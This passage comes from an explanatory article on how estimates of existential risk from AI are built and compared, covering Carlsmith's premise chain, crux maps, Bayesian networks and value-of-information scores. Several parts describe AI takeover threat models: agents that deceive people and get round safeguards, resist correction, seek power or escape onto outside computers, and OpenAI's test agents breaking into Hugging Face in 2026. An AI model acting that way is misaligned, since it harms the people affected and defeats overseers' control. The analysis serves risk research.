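A few people have given both kinds of estimate, so we can check how much the chain of premises matters. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 percent, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65 percent. Soares got 77 percent from three premises and 69 percent from a quick attempt at all six. In a survey of 42 forum readers, described below, overall estimates roughly matched the products of people's answers. The longer chain therefore seems to lower some people's estimates, but by far too little to explain why Carlsmith arrived at 5 percent and Soares at 77. Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 percent for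 the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version, so the two would disagree however many steps there were.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith made catastrophe, but not survival, depend on a chain of events. To illustrate, Soares supposed that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions would give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three.

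*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many separate routes to disaster and can make disaster look likely by slightly overestimating the chance of each. If six independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 47 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance, the total is 26 percent.

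### Missing routes and awkward definitions

Carlsmith's 5 percent covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, so it is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which a premise is false, such as one caused by a laboratory that built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. The figure also leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power or start a war. Lifland put the risk at 30 percent for the six premises and 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe from AI.

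Humanity could also lose control without a trillion-dollar disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) argues that competition may force companies to hand more and more decisions to AI because human judgment is too slow. If people gave power away peacefully, premise 4 would be false and the model would count the outcome as safe. Network models, which the next section covers, can include several such paths.

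Some of the differences between forecasts may also come from how people interpret the terms rather than from what they expect of AI. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80 percent chance of being possible by 2070, but AGI only a 40 percent chance of existing by then. One of them gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. The anonymous computer scientist gave premise 1 more than 99 percent, while Wallace gave it 10 percent.

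Lifland objected that the premises lead readers to ask whether some particular group of AI systems will take over. Lifland would rather ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody anywhere is likely to release a system that takes over. This framing makes safety look harder to achieve, because one careless developer could prevent it. Carlsmith agreed that such a state is necessary, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would raise too many unrelated questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI.

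### Uncertainty about each premise

A single probability for each premise doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall risk estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Even the central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind.

In 2022 Froolow, a health economist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this uncertainty "dissolves" much of the risk. The argument starts from a real effect of multiplying uncertain probabilities. Suppose each of three premises has a probability of either 20 or 80 percent, and each value is equally likely. The average product is 12.5 percent. But half the time at least two of the premises have the low value, and the product is about 3 percent or less. One time in eight, all three are high and the product is 51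 percent. A few very dangerous cases therefore pull the average far above the risk in half of all cases.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three online forums, using a version of Carlsmith's model that assumed AGI would be invented. Froolow then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the resulting risk estimates were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 was 50 percent or more. Froolow gave a headline estimate of 1.6 percent and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

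Critics challenged both the mixing of different people's answers and the choice of average. Froolow later gave figures that make it possible to separate the two effects:

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Different people's answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

One critic imagined two respondents, Aida, who gives all six steps 10 percent, and Bjorn, who gives them all 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.6 percent. Aida and Bjorn probably disagree about every step for the same underlying reason, so one of them is likely to be right about most steps. Mixing their answers creates 62 imaginary people whom neither would find convincing. Froolow replied that the answers in the real survey weren't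 strongly correlated, but mixing those answers still cut the simple mean from 17.3 to 9.6 percent.

The choice of average made an even bigger difference. Froolow used the geometric mean of odds, which the previous section described as a way to combine forecasts. But if the 5,000 results stand for ways the world might be, the chance of catastrophe is their simple mean, 9.6 percent.

Being unsure about the premises is therefore not a reason to think the risk is low. Froolow is right that a wide spread matters for planning, since the best policy for a 1 percent risk may be quite different from the best one for a 50 percent risk. But the spread comes from 42 people's opinions, which Froolow acknowledged may not be a good guide to the world.

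In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises a related doubt about the similar model by Cappelen and colleagues. Grossi argues that someone with no idea how likely each layer of protection is to fail should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are related. Froolow also starts from ignorance about the inputs but concludes that the risk is lower than people think.

### Which premises recent AI systems bear on

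*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to empirical claims, such as that AI systems develop misaligned goals and seek power to achieve them. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 provide much more evidence about some premises than others.

Forecasts of AI capabilities are most relevant to premise 1. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts for when AI will be able to do every economically valuable task better than people. The forecast dates range from 2027 to 2047, and the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026. APS systems need to excel only at certain tasks, so they should be possible at least as early. Carlsmith's 65 percent estimate that they would be possible by 2070 now looks too low.

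Premise 2 also looks stronger. Carlsmith's main doubt was whether companies would need systems that plan, since collections of specialised tools could do the work. The leading companies now compete to build agents that carry out long tasks on their own. It is less clear how well these agents understand what they could gain from power.

Even if these two premises were certain, the probability of catastrophe would be only 9.9 percent if Carlsmith's other figures stayed the same. So Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10 percent must also reflect greater worry about the later premises or about routes outside the model. Earlier arrival could be a reason for such worry, because it leaves less time to prepare. Soares said the odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070.

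The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to premises 3 and 4 because it showed that a leading developer could fail to keep its agents within bounds. But the agents were being tested and not yet in general use, the damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and an agent that breaks rules to complete a task isn't necessarily seeking power. One failure also doesn't show that building a safe agent is much harder than building an unsafe one.

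The best evidence so far on premise 5 is how people respond to warnings. Soares thought civilisation had squandered the warning from the coronavirus pandemic and expected it to squander warnings about AI too. Carlsmith pointed to the backlash against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. OpenAI paused parts of its development after the attack, but the US administration has largely resisted binding regulation. None of this shows whether people could regain control from systems much more capable than today's, the question that most divides Carlsmith from the superforecasters. No experiment on an AI system can settle premise 6, because the premise depends on what makes a future good.

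## How do crux maps and network models represent the debate?

A crux map can show several routes to catastrophe and a single claim that affects more than one of them, whereas a chain of premises such as Carlsmith's follows one route. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew an early crux map in August 2019, and later projects built on it.

### The 2019 diagram

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps hypotheses, arguments, disaster scenarios and research approaches as boxes joined by arrows. The hypotheses are phrased as questions, with arrows for "Yes", "No" and "Defer", the last for people who think a question is too unclear to answer yet. An arrow means that accepting one box is a reason to favour or doubt the next, not that the first logically implies the second. Cottier and Shah told readers to check the reasoning beside each arrow before following it.

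They left out important premises that hardly anyone in the field seemed to dispute. Their examples were:

- orthogonality, the idea that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal
- the complexity of value, the idea that no simple formula captures what people care about
- Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a powerful optimiser to find the cases where an approximation of human values goes wrong
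- the assumption that people will use AI where mistakes could be catastrophic

A map of disagreement can reasonably leave out claims that everyone accepts, because those claims can't explain why people disagree. But the omissions mean that the diagram isn't a complete argument that AI is dangerous, and a sceptic who rejects one of the missing premises won't find it there. Researchers can also begin to dispute a premise, or its importance, after somebody has drawn the map. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks models pick up an understanding of human values from human writing, could accept that those values are complex and still deny that their complexity makes alignment hard.

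One path through the diagram starts with whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing its own goals. One reason to think it will is that agents might be more efficient than other designs. A yes answer supports a scenario in which a superintelligent system pursues its goals and resists correction. It also makes a catastrophic failure more likely to be very hard to foresee, because such a system might deceive people and find a way round each safeguard. Someone who follows this path has reason to favour research that aims for something close to a mathematical proof that a system is aligned.

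Answering "no" leads towards "comprehensive AI services", the researcher Eric Drexler's idea that many specialised systems would together have superintelligent abilities, but none would be a general agent. If AI develops that way, people are more likely to notice failures, and developers can correct course. Two researchers arguing about whether safety requires proofs may therefore disagree because they have different views on whether advanced AI will be a general agent.

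AI systems built since 2019 provide evidence about several of the hypotheses. One was that the machine learning of the time would scale up to AGI without fundamental changes. This now looks much more plausible, because today's leading models still come from training large neural networks. Another was that AI would continue to lack broad abilities and long-term goals. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss medicine, and companies compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks. But these companies also run many copies of a model side by side and connect them to specialised tools, which partly resembles Drexler's picture.

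It is less clear whether failures will be hard to notice. People found out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, but that is weak evidence about systems that are better at hiding what they do.

Readers of the diagram soon found gaps. It covered accidents with AI but not misuse, and it didn't show how soon AGI might arrive. One reader suggested adding the question of whether AI developers will be careful by default, and one of the mapmakers agreed that this was a crux. Another reader asked why an arrow led from agents to a box about AI outcompeting humans economically. The mapmaker could suggest a reason but, after a few months, wasn't certain it was the original one.

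### Modeling Transformative AI Risk

Cottier and others tried to fill such gaps in a larger project, which Manheim (2021) introduced in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The team wanted to map the main hypotheses about catastrophic risk from AI, then turn the map into software that could calculate probabilities. They based the map on a literature review, their own understanding and feedback from outside researchers, and described it in eight online posts. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022.

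The map consists of modules, each with its own smaller diagram. "High-level machine intelligence" is the project's term for something close to AGI.

| Module | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and priors | What human evolution and other comparisons suggest about machine intelligence |
| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Which technologies could produce it, and when |
| Takeoff | Whether AI improves itself, how suddenly progress speeds up, and whether one project pulls ahead |
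| Learned optimization | Whether training produces a system with goals of its own |
| Safety research | How the success of different research programmes would change the risk |
| Failure modes | The routes to catastrophe |

*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) describes two groups of routes to catastrophe. In the first, one project or coalition gains enough power to overcome all opposition and has bad aims, either because its AI is misaligned or because the people directing it have bad intentions. The map therefore includes a form of misuse, which the 2019 diagram left out.

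In the second group of three routes, humanity loses control although no single project wins. Two come from Paul Christiano's scenarios of influence-seeking AI and easily measured goals. In the third, AI systems do exactly what their owners ask, and make competition between people so fierce that it destroys most of what people value. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can still consider this route likely. None of the three requires the trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

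The modules feed into one another. For example, the takeoff module supplies the growth rate used to calculate whether a project could outgrow the rest of the world economy. Suppose a project starts with 1 percent of world output and the rest of the economy stands still. If the project grows tenfold every year, it will produce half of world output after about two years. If it doubles every year, it will take more than six and a half years. A three-year lead over its rivals would be enough in the first case but not in the second, so a disagreement about growth can lead to a disagreement about whether one project can take over.

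### What the project left unfinished

The team used Analytica, a program for making decision models, to finish a version of the map without probabilities. Aryeh Englander, one of the project's leaders, wrote in an online comment that they had also built a dashboard where people could enter their own numbers and see the results. Englander said they had not yet done much of the quantitative work or the formal elicitation of estimates from experts.

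The team planned to ask experts for a range of probabilities for each uncertain claim. The software would then draw values from those ranges thousands of times and combine the results (Monte Carlo simulation). Manheim explained in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2021) why the team didn't start by asking for numbers. Experts use the same terms in different ways, so they might answer different questions without realising it. People who don't already worry about a danger such as learned optimization may also not know the term, and if only those who know it can answer, the sample will over-represent people who are worried about it.

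The team therefore designed a sorting task. Participants receive cards with terms from AI safety, group them in whatever way seems useful and explain their choices. They can add cards or put the same one in several groups. When Manheim described the method, the team had tested it only on themselves, and the only way they had found to summarise the results was to describe the conversations at length.

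The map was also incomplete. Cottier and colleagues had not finished the module on whether advanced AI will be an agent, the question at the start of the path traced above. They acknowledged that their treatment of failure modes was too black and white. It did not allow for humanity to lose control temporarily and recover, or for aligned and misaligned systems to coexist.

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) built a smaller model that did produce numbers, starting from Carlsmith's premises instead of the full map. Their model represents both uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen and the spread of experts' estimates. They thought the spread was especially important in this field, where one expert may estimate 15 percent and another 80 percent.

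At a workshop on the model, participants had trouble with the premises. For instance, even if alignment is hard, some developers may manage it, and their systems could help defend against misaligned ones. To judge how likely a disaster is, a person would have to estimate the likelihood with and without such defenders and combine the estimates. The participants suggested splitting the premise into one about how hard it is to build aligned systems and another about how likely developers are to build misaligned ones.

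### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network can represent such dependence exactly. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table giving each variable's probability for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. The arrows may not form a loop.

Here is a small invented example, using two hypotheses from the 2019 diagram:

- *A*: the first AGI is a goal-directed agent.
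- *H*: its failures are hard to notice.
- *C*: a catastrophe follows.

Arrows run from *A* to *H* and from both *A* and *H* to *C*. Suppose a researcher gives *A* a probability of 50 percent, and *H* a probability of 60 percent if *A* is true and 20 percent if it is false. The researcher also estimates the risk of catastrophe in each of the four possible cases. For each case, the calculation multiplies the probability of the case by the risk if it occurs:

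| Agent? | Failures hard to notice? | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% × 60% = 30% | 50% | 15 points |
| Yes | No | 50% × 40% = 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| No | Yes | 50% × 20% = 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| No | No | 50% × 80% = 40% | 5% | 2 points |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **21%** |

The general formula is P(*C*) = Σ P(*A*) × P(*H*|*A*) × P(*C*|*A*,*H*), where the sum covers all four cases.

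Suppose the researcher would support a pause in AI development if the risk was at least 15 percent. With these numbers, they support it. Lowering the 50 percent in the first row to 20 percent would cut the total to 12 percent and change their mind, so that entry is a crux. The 20 percent in the third row is not a crux, because lowering it even to zero would leave the total at 19 percent, and the researcher would still support a pause.

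A whole hypothesis can also be a crux. If the researcher learned that the first AGI would not be an agent, their estimate would fall to 8 percent and they would stop supporting a pause. If they learned that it would be, their estimate would rise to 34 percent.

Evidence about the node at the end of an arrow also changes the probability of the node at its start. Failures are hard to notice in 40 percent of cases, and the AGI is an agent in 75 percent of those. Someone who learns that failures are hard to notice should therefore raise the probability that the AGI is an agent from 50 to 75 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 42.5 percent.

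Discovering that a fact is true can change the risk estimate by a different amount than making it true. If the researcher finds that failures are easy to notice, this is also evidence that the AGI is not an agent, and the risk falls to 6.7 percent. If a laboratory instead makes failures easy to notice by building better monitoring tools, the tools don't affect whether the AGI is an agent, so that probability stays at 50 percent and the risk falls to 7.5 percent. The difference is small here but could be large in another network.

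A map can be used to calculate a policy's effects only if its arrows represent causes. In the 2019 diagram and the MTAIR map, many arrows show only that one claim is evidence about another. Adding probabilities to such a map would help people update their beliefs but wouldn't necessarily show what a policy would achieve.

A network can also represent a hidden common cause, such as humanity's general competence at handling dangerous technology, but only if the modeller thinks of it and adds a variable for it with an arrow to each stage of the crisis.

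### Why the tables grow so quickly

A yes-or-no variable with no arrows pointing to it needs one probability. Each arrow from another yes-or-no variable doubles that number, because every existing case splits into two. A variable with three arrows therefore needs eight probabilities. One with ten needs 1,024, and few experts would have the patience to give that many thoughtful answers.

Leaving out arrows saves a lot of work, since a table covering every combination of 23 yes-or-no variables would need more than 8 million numbers. But each missing arrow is also a claim about the world. If a mapmaker leaves out an arrow from competition between companies to careless deployment, the two are unrelated in the network unless they are connected in some other way.

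The MTAIR team also took a shortcut by making some variables follow automatically from others. For example, it counted AI as misaligned only if several conditions were all true. Such rules need no table of estimates, but they contributed to the black-and-white logic that Cottier and colleagues regretted.

Another shortcut is to fill missing entries with the least informative value, which for a yes-or-no variable is 50 percent. This can be a bad guess. If the researcher above had left the last row blank and the software had filled in 50 percent, the total risk would have risen from 21 to 39 percent.

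### Using language models to draw the map

Building a network by hand can take experts days. For a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, designed a system called AMTAIR that uses language models to extract networks from written arguments. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the text, lists the claims and identifies which ones influence which.
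2. A program writes a question for each entry in the probability tables.
3. The language model answers the questions, using numbers in the text if there are any and otherwise interpreting words such as "likely".
4. The program checks the network for loops and inconsistent probabilities, fills in missing entries, and draws an interactive diagram.

People can correct the list of claims and arrows before the system adds any numbers.

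Meyer first tried this on a standard textbook example with the same shape as the network above. Rain and a sprinkler each make the grass wet, and people usually leave the sprinkler off when it rains. The system found the three variables and three arrows. But the input contained no numbers, so the system supplied them, turning "usually" into a 99 percent chance that the sprinkler is off. The thesis also appears to swap two of the totals. It lists a 32 percent chance of wet grass and a 45 percent chance that the sprinkler is on, but the tables imply roughly the reverse.

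Carlsmith's report was a harder test. The system turned it into a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows. An extract from this network gives a 20.8 percent chance that humanity loses power to AI, and a 95 percent chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Those figures imply a risk of about 20 percent, but the same extract lists it as 5 percent. The system probably attached the 20.8 percent to the wrong step, because it is exactly the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises. Carlsmith's own figure for disempowerment, which combines all five premises leading to it, is 5.4 percent. A reader who knew the report would probably notice the mistake, but a policymaker looking at the diagram might not.

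Meyer also asked two people with experience in formal logic to extract networks by hand from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on the dangers of near-term AI. They agreed almost completely about the main causes and effects, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points, partly because the paper used phrases such as "may intensify". This result supports Meyer's decision to extract the structure before the numbers. It also suggests that some of the numbers in such networks come from the reader rather than the text.

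Meyer's case study of that paper only predicts how well AMTAIR would perform on it, and the thesis leaves thorough testing to future work. Meyer describes the prototype as "prone to puzzling failures when encountering the unexpected".

A more systematic test of related abilities suggests that language models can struggle with structure too. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested a language model on the links in networks whose correct structure was already known. The model was right about the direction of a link 93 percent of the time, but about whether a link existed only 66 percent of the time. The paper attributes some of the errors to odd choices in the networks themselves. The task also differed from Meyer's because the model had to judge how the world works, not what an author believed. But a system that fills gaps in an argument with its own judgment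 could make the same kind of mistake.

A Bayesian network can't contain loops, so some arguments don't fit into one. For example, if better AI attracts investment and investment produces better AI, the arrows form a loop. A modeller can avoid the loop by using a separate variable for each year, but this requires many more table entries. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes using language models to extract maps that allow loops from texts, including a newspaper article about ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger and co-authors.

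### Mapping arguments without probabilities

Language models can also compare people's reasons without putting numbers on them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. For each conclusion, the models listed the speaker's premises and sorted them into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

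Speakers left at least one premise unstated in 76 percent of the arguments, so the models had to infer it. For example, Roman Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because control would require extremely complex software that never had a bug. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. That seems fair, but a speaker might reject other premises that a model supplies.

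The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs on existential risk, 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on human relationships. The disputes about existential risk mostly concerned forecasts and what causes what. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, for instance, both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI can do today, but they disagreed about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

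If this is typical, evidence could in principle settle much of the argument about existential risk. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample of safety researchers. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that led them to their opinions.

### Are the maps useful?

A good map separately labels claims that people might otherwise confuse. Cottier and Shah, for example, distinguished a sudden jump in ability on the way to AGI from one that happens afterwards. Published work had often blurred the two. Someone who expects steady progress until AGI and a sudden jump after it can point to both boxes on the map instead of arguing about whether takeoff will be "fast".

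A map also makes omissions easier to find. Readers of the 2019 diagram could see from the boxes and arrows alone that it had no box for misuse, and the workshop participants could see in the same way that one of Carlsmith's premises contained two questions.

The people who draw a crux map decide which questions it includes. Cottier and Shah said they had chosen a part of the debate that interested them. Someone who thinks the main danger is a company using obedient AI to seize power could have answered every question on their diagram without mentioning that danger. Using language models doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to choose the texts and the instructions.

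Maps are also hard to keep up to date. Cottier and Shah used Google Drawings, which can't check whether an arrow is missing. In October 2021 a reader began rebuilding their diagram in software for Bayesian networks, but felt uneasy about reworking it without consulting them, and asked whether anyone still used it and whether a newer version existed. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the MTAIR team for only one year, and editing the team's full map required a paid Analytica licence. The team's posts and summary report all predate ChatGPT.

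The numbers in a map can look more reliable than they are. *AI X-Risk*, an essay that combines estimates from several sources, puts the risk from misaligned AGI at 1.68 percent by 2070, plus or minus 1.25 points. With a margin that wide, the second decimal place is meaningless. Meyer similarly calculates that compulsory safety certification would cut the risk in Carlsmith's model from about 5 to 1.2 percent, but this relies on a guess that certification would be 80 to 90 percent effective, so the result is also mostly a guess.

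Meyer replies to this objection that people who call a disaster "highly likely" are already using probabilities, and that writing them down lets others challenge them. Modellers can also use ranges instead of single figures. Knowing whether a probability is closer to 10 or 90 percent is often enough, and the model can show where more precision would matter.

Numerical estimates are easier to defend for narrower risks. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* presents nine probabilistic models of cyberattacks that use AI, inspired by methods that US nuclear regulators adopted in 1975. A critic asked whether experts would do better to estimate the total annual risk directly. Jakub Krys, defending the models, replied that experts in the team's workshops had preferred narrow questions. Their preference doesn't prove that the combined answer is more accurate. Records of real attacks could eventually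 help to test that, but a model of human extinction can't be tested this way.

There is little evidence that maps have changed anyone's mind about AI risk or improved a decision. Meyer reports that some researchers found the extracted diagrams useful and that users had "aha" moments, but doesn't say how many or compare them with people who read only the original text. The most visible result of the 2019 diagram is the MTAIR map, which inspired Meyer's system.

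The best precedent is a long dispute, described by Martin and colleagues, over what to do with old oil platforms off the coast of Santa Barbara, California. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, goals and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan, which became state law. However, they were deciding what to do with existing structures, and could agree on a plan without first agreeing on the probability of an existential catastrophe.

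## How can one find the questions that would narrow a disagreement?

A crux map can list dozens of contested claims without showing which are most worth investigating. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure this with two scores. "Value of information" is how much one person expects to learn from the answer to a question, and "value of discrimination" is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines both scores and uses them in a joint study by people who disagreed about the danger from AI.

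### What one person expects to learn

Let *U* be the "ultimate question", such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Let *c* be a possible crux, an event that people could observe much sooner. For instance, *c* might be that by 2030 an AI system escapes onto outside computers and stays there for a month.

A good crux has a fair chance of happening and would change the person's estimate. An event that would completely change someone's mind has little value if they are almost sure it won't happen. The formula is:

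VOI = P(*c*) × D[P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)] + P(¬*c*) × D[P(*U*|¬*c*), P(*U*)]

Here P(*U*) is the person's current probability of catastrophe, and ¬*c* means that *c* doesn't happen. D measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

D[*p*, *q*] = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero if the two probabilities are the same. Some forecasting contests score people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and D is the expected improvement in score from switching from *q* to *p* if *p* is right. The Institute uses base-10 logarithms.

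Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent, which is a reason not to simply count percentage points. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) add a theoretical reason in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. They show that there is no decision for which the plain distance between an old and a new belief measures what the information was worth, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence does measure it for at least one decision.

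Take two more invented researchers, Amir and Beth:

| | Amir | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that *c* happens | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 5% | 1% |
| **Chance of catastrophe overall** | **20%** | **1.4%** |
| Value of information | 0.034 | 0.0015 |
| Share of the maximum | 15% | 5% |

For Amir, D is 0.026 if *c* happens and 0.041 if it doesn't. He thinks the two cases are equally likely, so his value of information is the average, 0.034.

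The last row gives each score as a share of the value of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The crystal ball would be worth 0.217 to Amir but only 0.032 to Beth, who is already fairly sure of the answer. The Institute mostly reports this share because otherwise every question would look worthless to people who think the risk is tiny. By either measure, Amir has more reason than Beth to learn about *c*.

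### What happens to the gap

Amir and Beth are now 18.6 percentage points apart. If *c* happens, the gap will grow to 30 points, even though both will be more worried. If it doesn't happen, the gap will shrink to 4 points. Amir, who thinks *c* has an even chance, expects an average gap of 17 points, while Beth expects 6.6.

Both therefore expect the answer to bring their estimates closer, but each expects the other's estimate to move. Amir expects his own estimate to average 20 percent, his current figure, and Beth's to average 3 percent. Beth expects her own to average 1.4 percent and Amir's to fall to 8 percent on average.

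The Institute's formula for value of discrimination combines the two views:

VOD = G − [P(*c*) × G₁ + P(¬*c*) × G₂]

G is the disagreement now, G₁ is the disagreement if *c* happens, and G₂ is the disagreement if it doesn't. Each is the sum of D in both directions, D[*a*, *b*] + D[*b*, *a*], where *a* and *b* are the two people's probabilities of catastrophe. P(*c*) is a compromise between their views, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Amir's odds are 1 to 1 and Beth's are 1 to 9, so the compromise is 1 to 3, or 25 percent.

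For Amir and Beth, G is 0.232, G₁ is 0.303 and G₂ is 0.029. The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.097, so the value of discrimination is about 0.13, or 58 percent of their current disagreement. A question with a positive score is a "convergent crux", while one with a negative score is a "divergent crux" and is expected to leave the two people further apart.

The answer to a question can narrow a disagreement even if it changes only one person's estimate. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 60 percent whether or not AGI arrives. Bob also puts it at 60 percent if AGI arrives, but he is 99 percent sure it won't. If AGI did arrive, Bob's estimate would rise to 60 percent and Alice's would stay the same, so they would agree.

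Two participants in the study, called Vincent and Stella, show how the answer to a question can widen a disagreement. They considered whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Vincent saw such growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella noted that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so a yes would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems.

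| | Vincent | Stella | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such growth | 35% | 52% | |
| Risk if it happens | 60% | 1% | 59 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 13.9% | 19.8% | 6 points |
| **Risk overall** | **30%** | **10%** | **20 points** |

On these figures, Vincent should expect an average gap of about 24 points after they learn the answer, and Stella about 34, both larger than the current 20. Waiting for the answer won't settle their argument, but the question is still worth asking because it shows that they have different catastrophes in mind.

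### Conditional trees

Someone has to think of the questions before the scores can be used to rank them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of getting questions from experts. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each branching point is an event that makes the final outcome more or less likely.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Institute interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer first asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000, by 2100. Interviewees then suggested events that were at least 10 percent likely to happen by 2030 and would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best one, added detail and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They then did the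 same for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The Institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic events that were unlikely to happen, which limits how much one can expect to learn from asking about them. A team of question writers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, sometimes loosening the conditions to make a yes more likely.

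Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. Five people who knew the worried experts' views well stood in for the experts because the experts had less time. A longer survey included eleven of the questions, and the organisers later added two more. The eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts each answered a few chosen at random. The superforecasters' average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.25 percent, and the experts' was 17 percent.

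These are some of the highest-scoring questions, with each group's average value of information as a share of the maximum:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI accidentally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
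| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters seemed to learn most from concrete harm, while the experts also gave a lot of weight to whether alignment had succeeded. The last event raised the experts' estimates by about half on average but lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters thought that a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

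The rankings are fragile, and none of the differences between questions within a group was statistically significant. The superforecasters' 3.6 percent for the second event comes mostly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but said that if it happened, their risk estimate would rise from 0.1 to 10 percent. The question scored 25 percent of the maximum for that person and averaged about 0.5 percent for the other seven. The stand-ins were also poor judges of what the experts would find informative. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, picked at random from the bottom half of the first round, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

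Seven of the superforecasters also considered every combination of the first four events in the table, all of which had scored highly. By then their average estimate of the extinction risk had risen to 0.94 percent, mainly because one of them had gone from 1 to 4.2 percent. If all four events happened, the average would rise to about 10 percent, which is still lower than the experts' estimate before any of the events had happened.

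### Are these questions better than popular ones?

McCaslin and colleagues compared their 13 surveyed questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters judged nine of the 13 more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

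The comparison is biased towards the interview questions, though, because most of the 13 had survived a first round in which the same superforecasters looked for informative questions, while the organisers chose the other ten mainly for their popularity. People often forecast things simply because they find them interesting, and the ten included questions about AI films and chess. The two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the first round came 13th and 20th out of 23. So the advantage seems to come from interviewing experts and then filtering their suggestions, and interviews alone might not achieve much.

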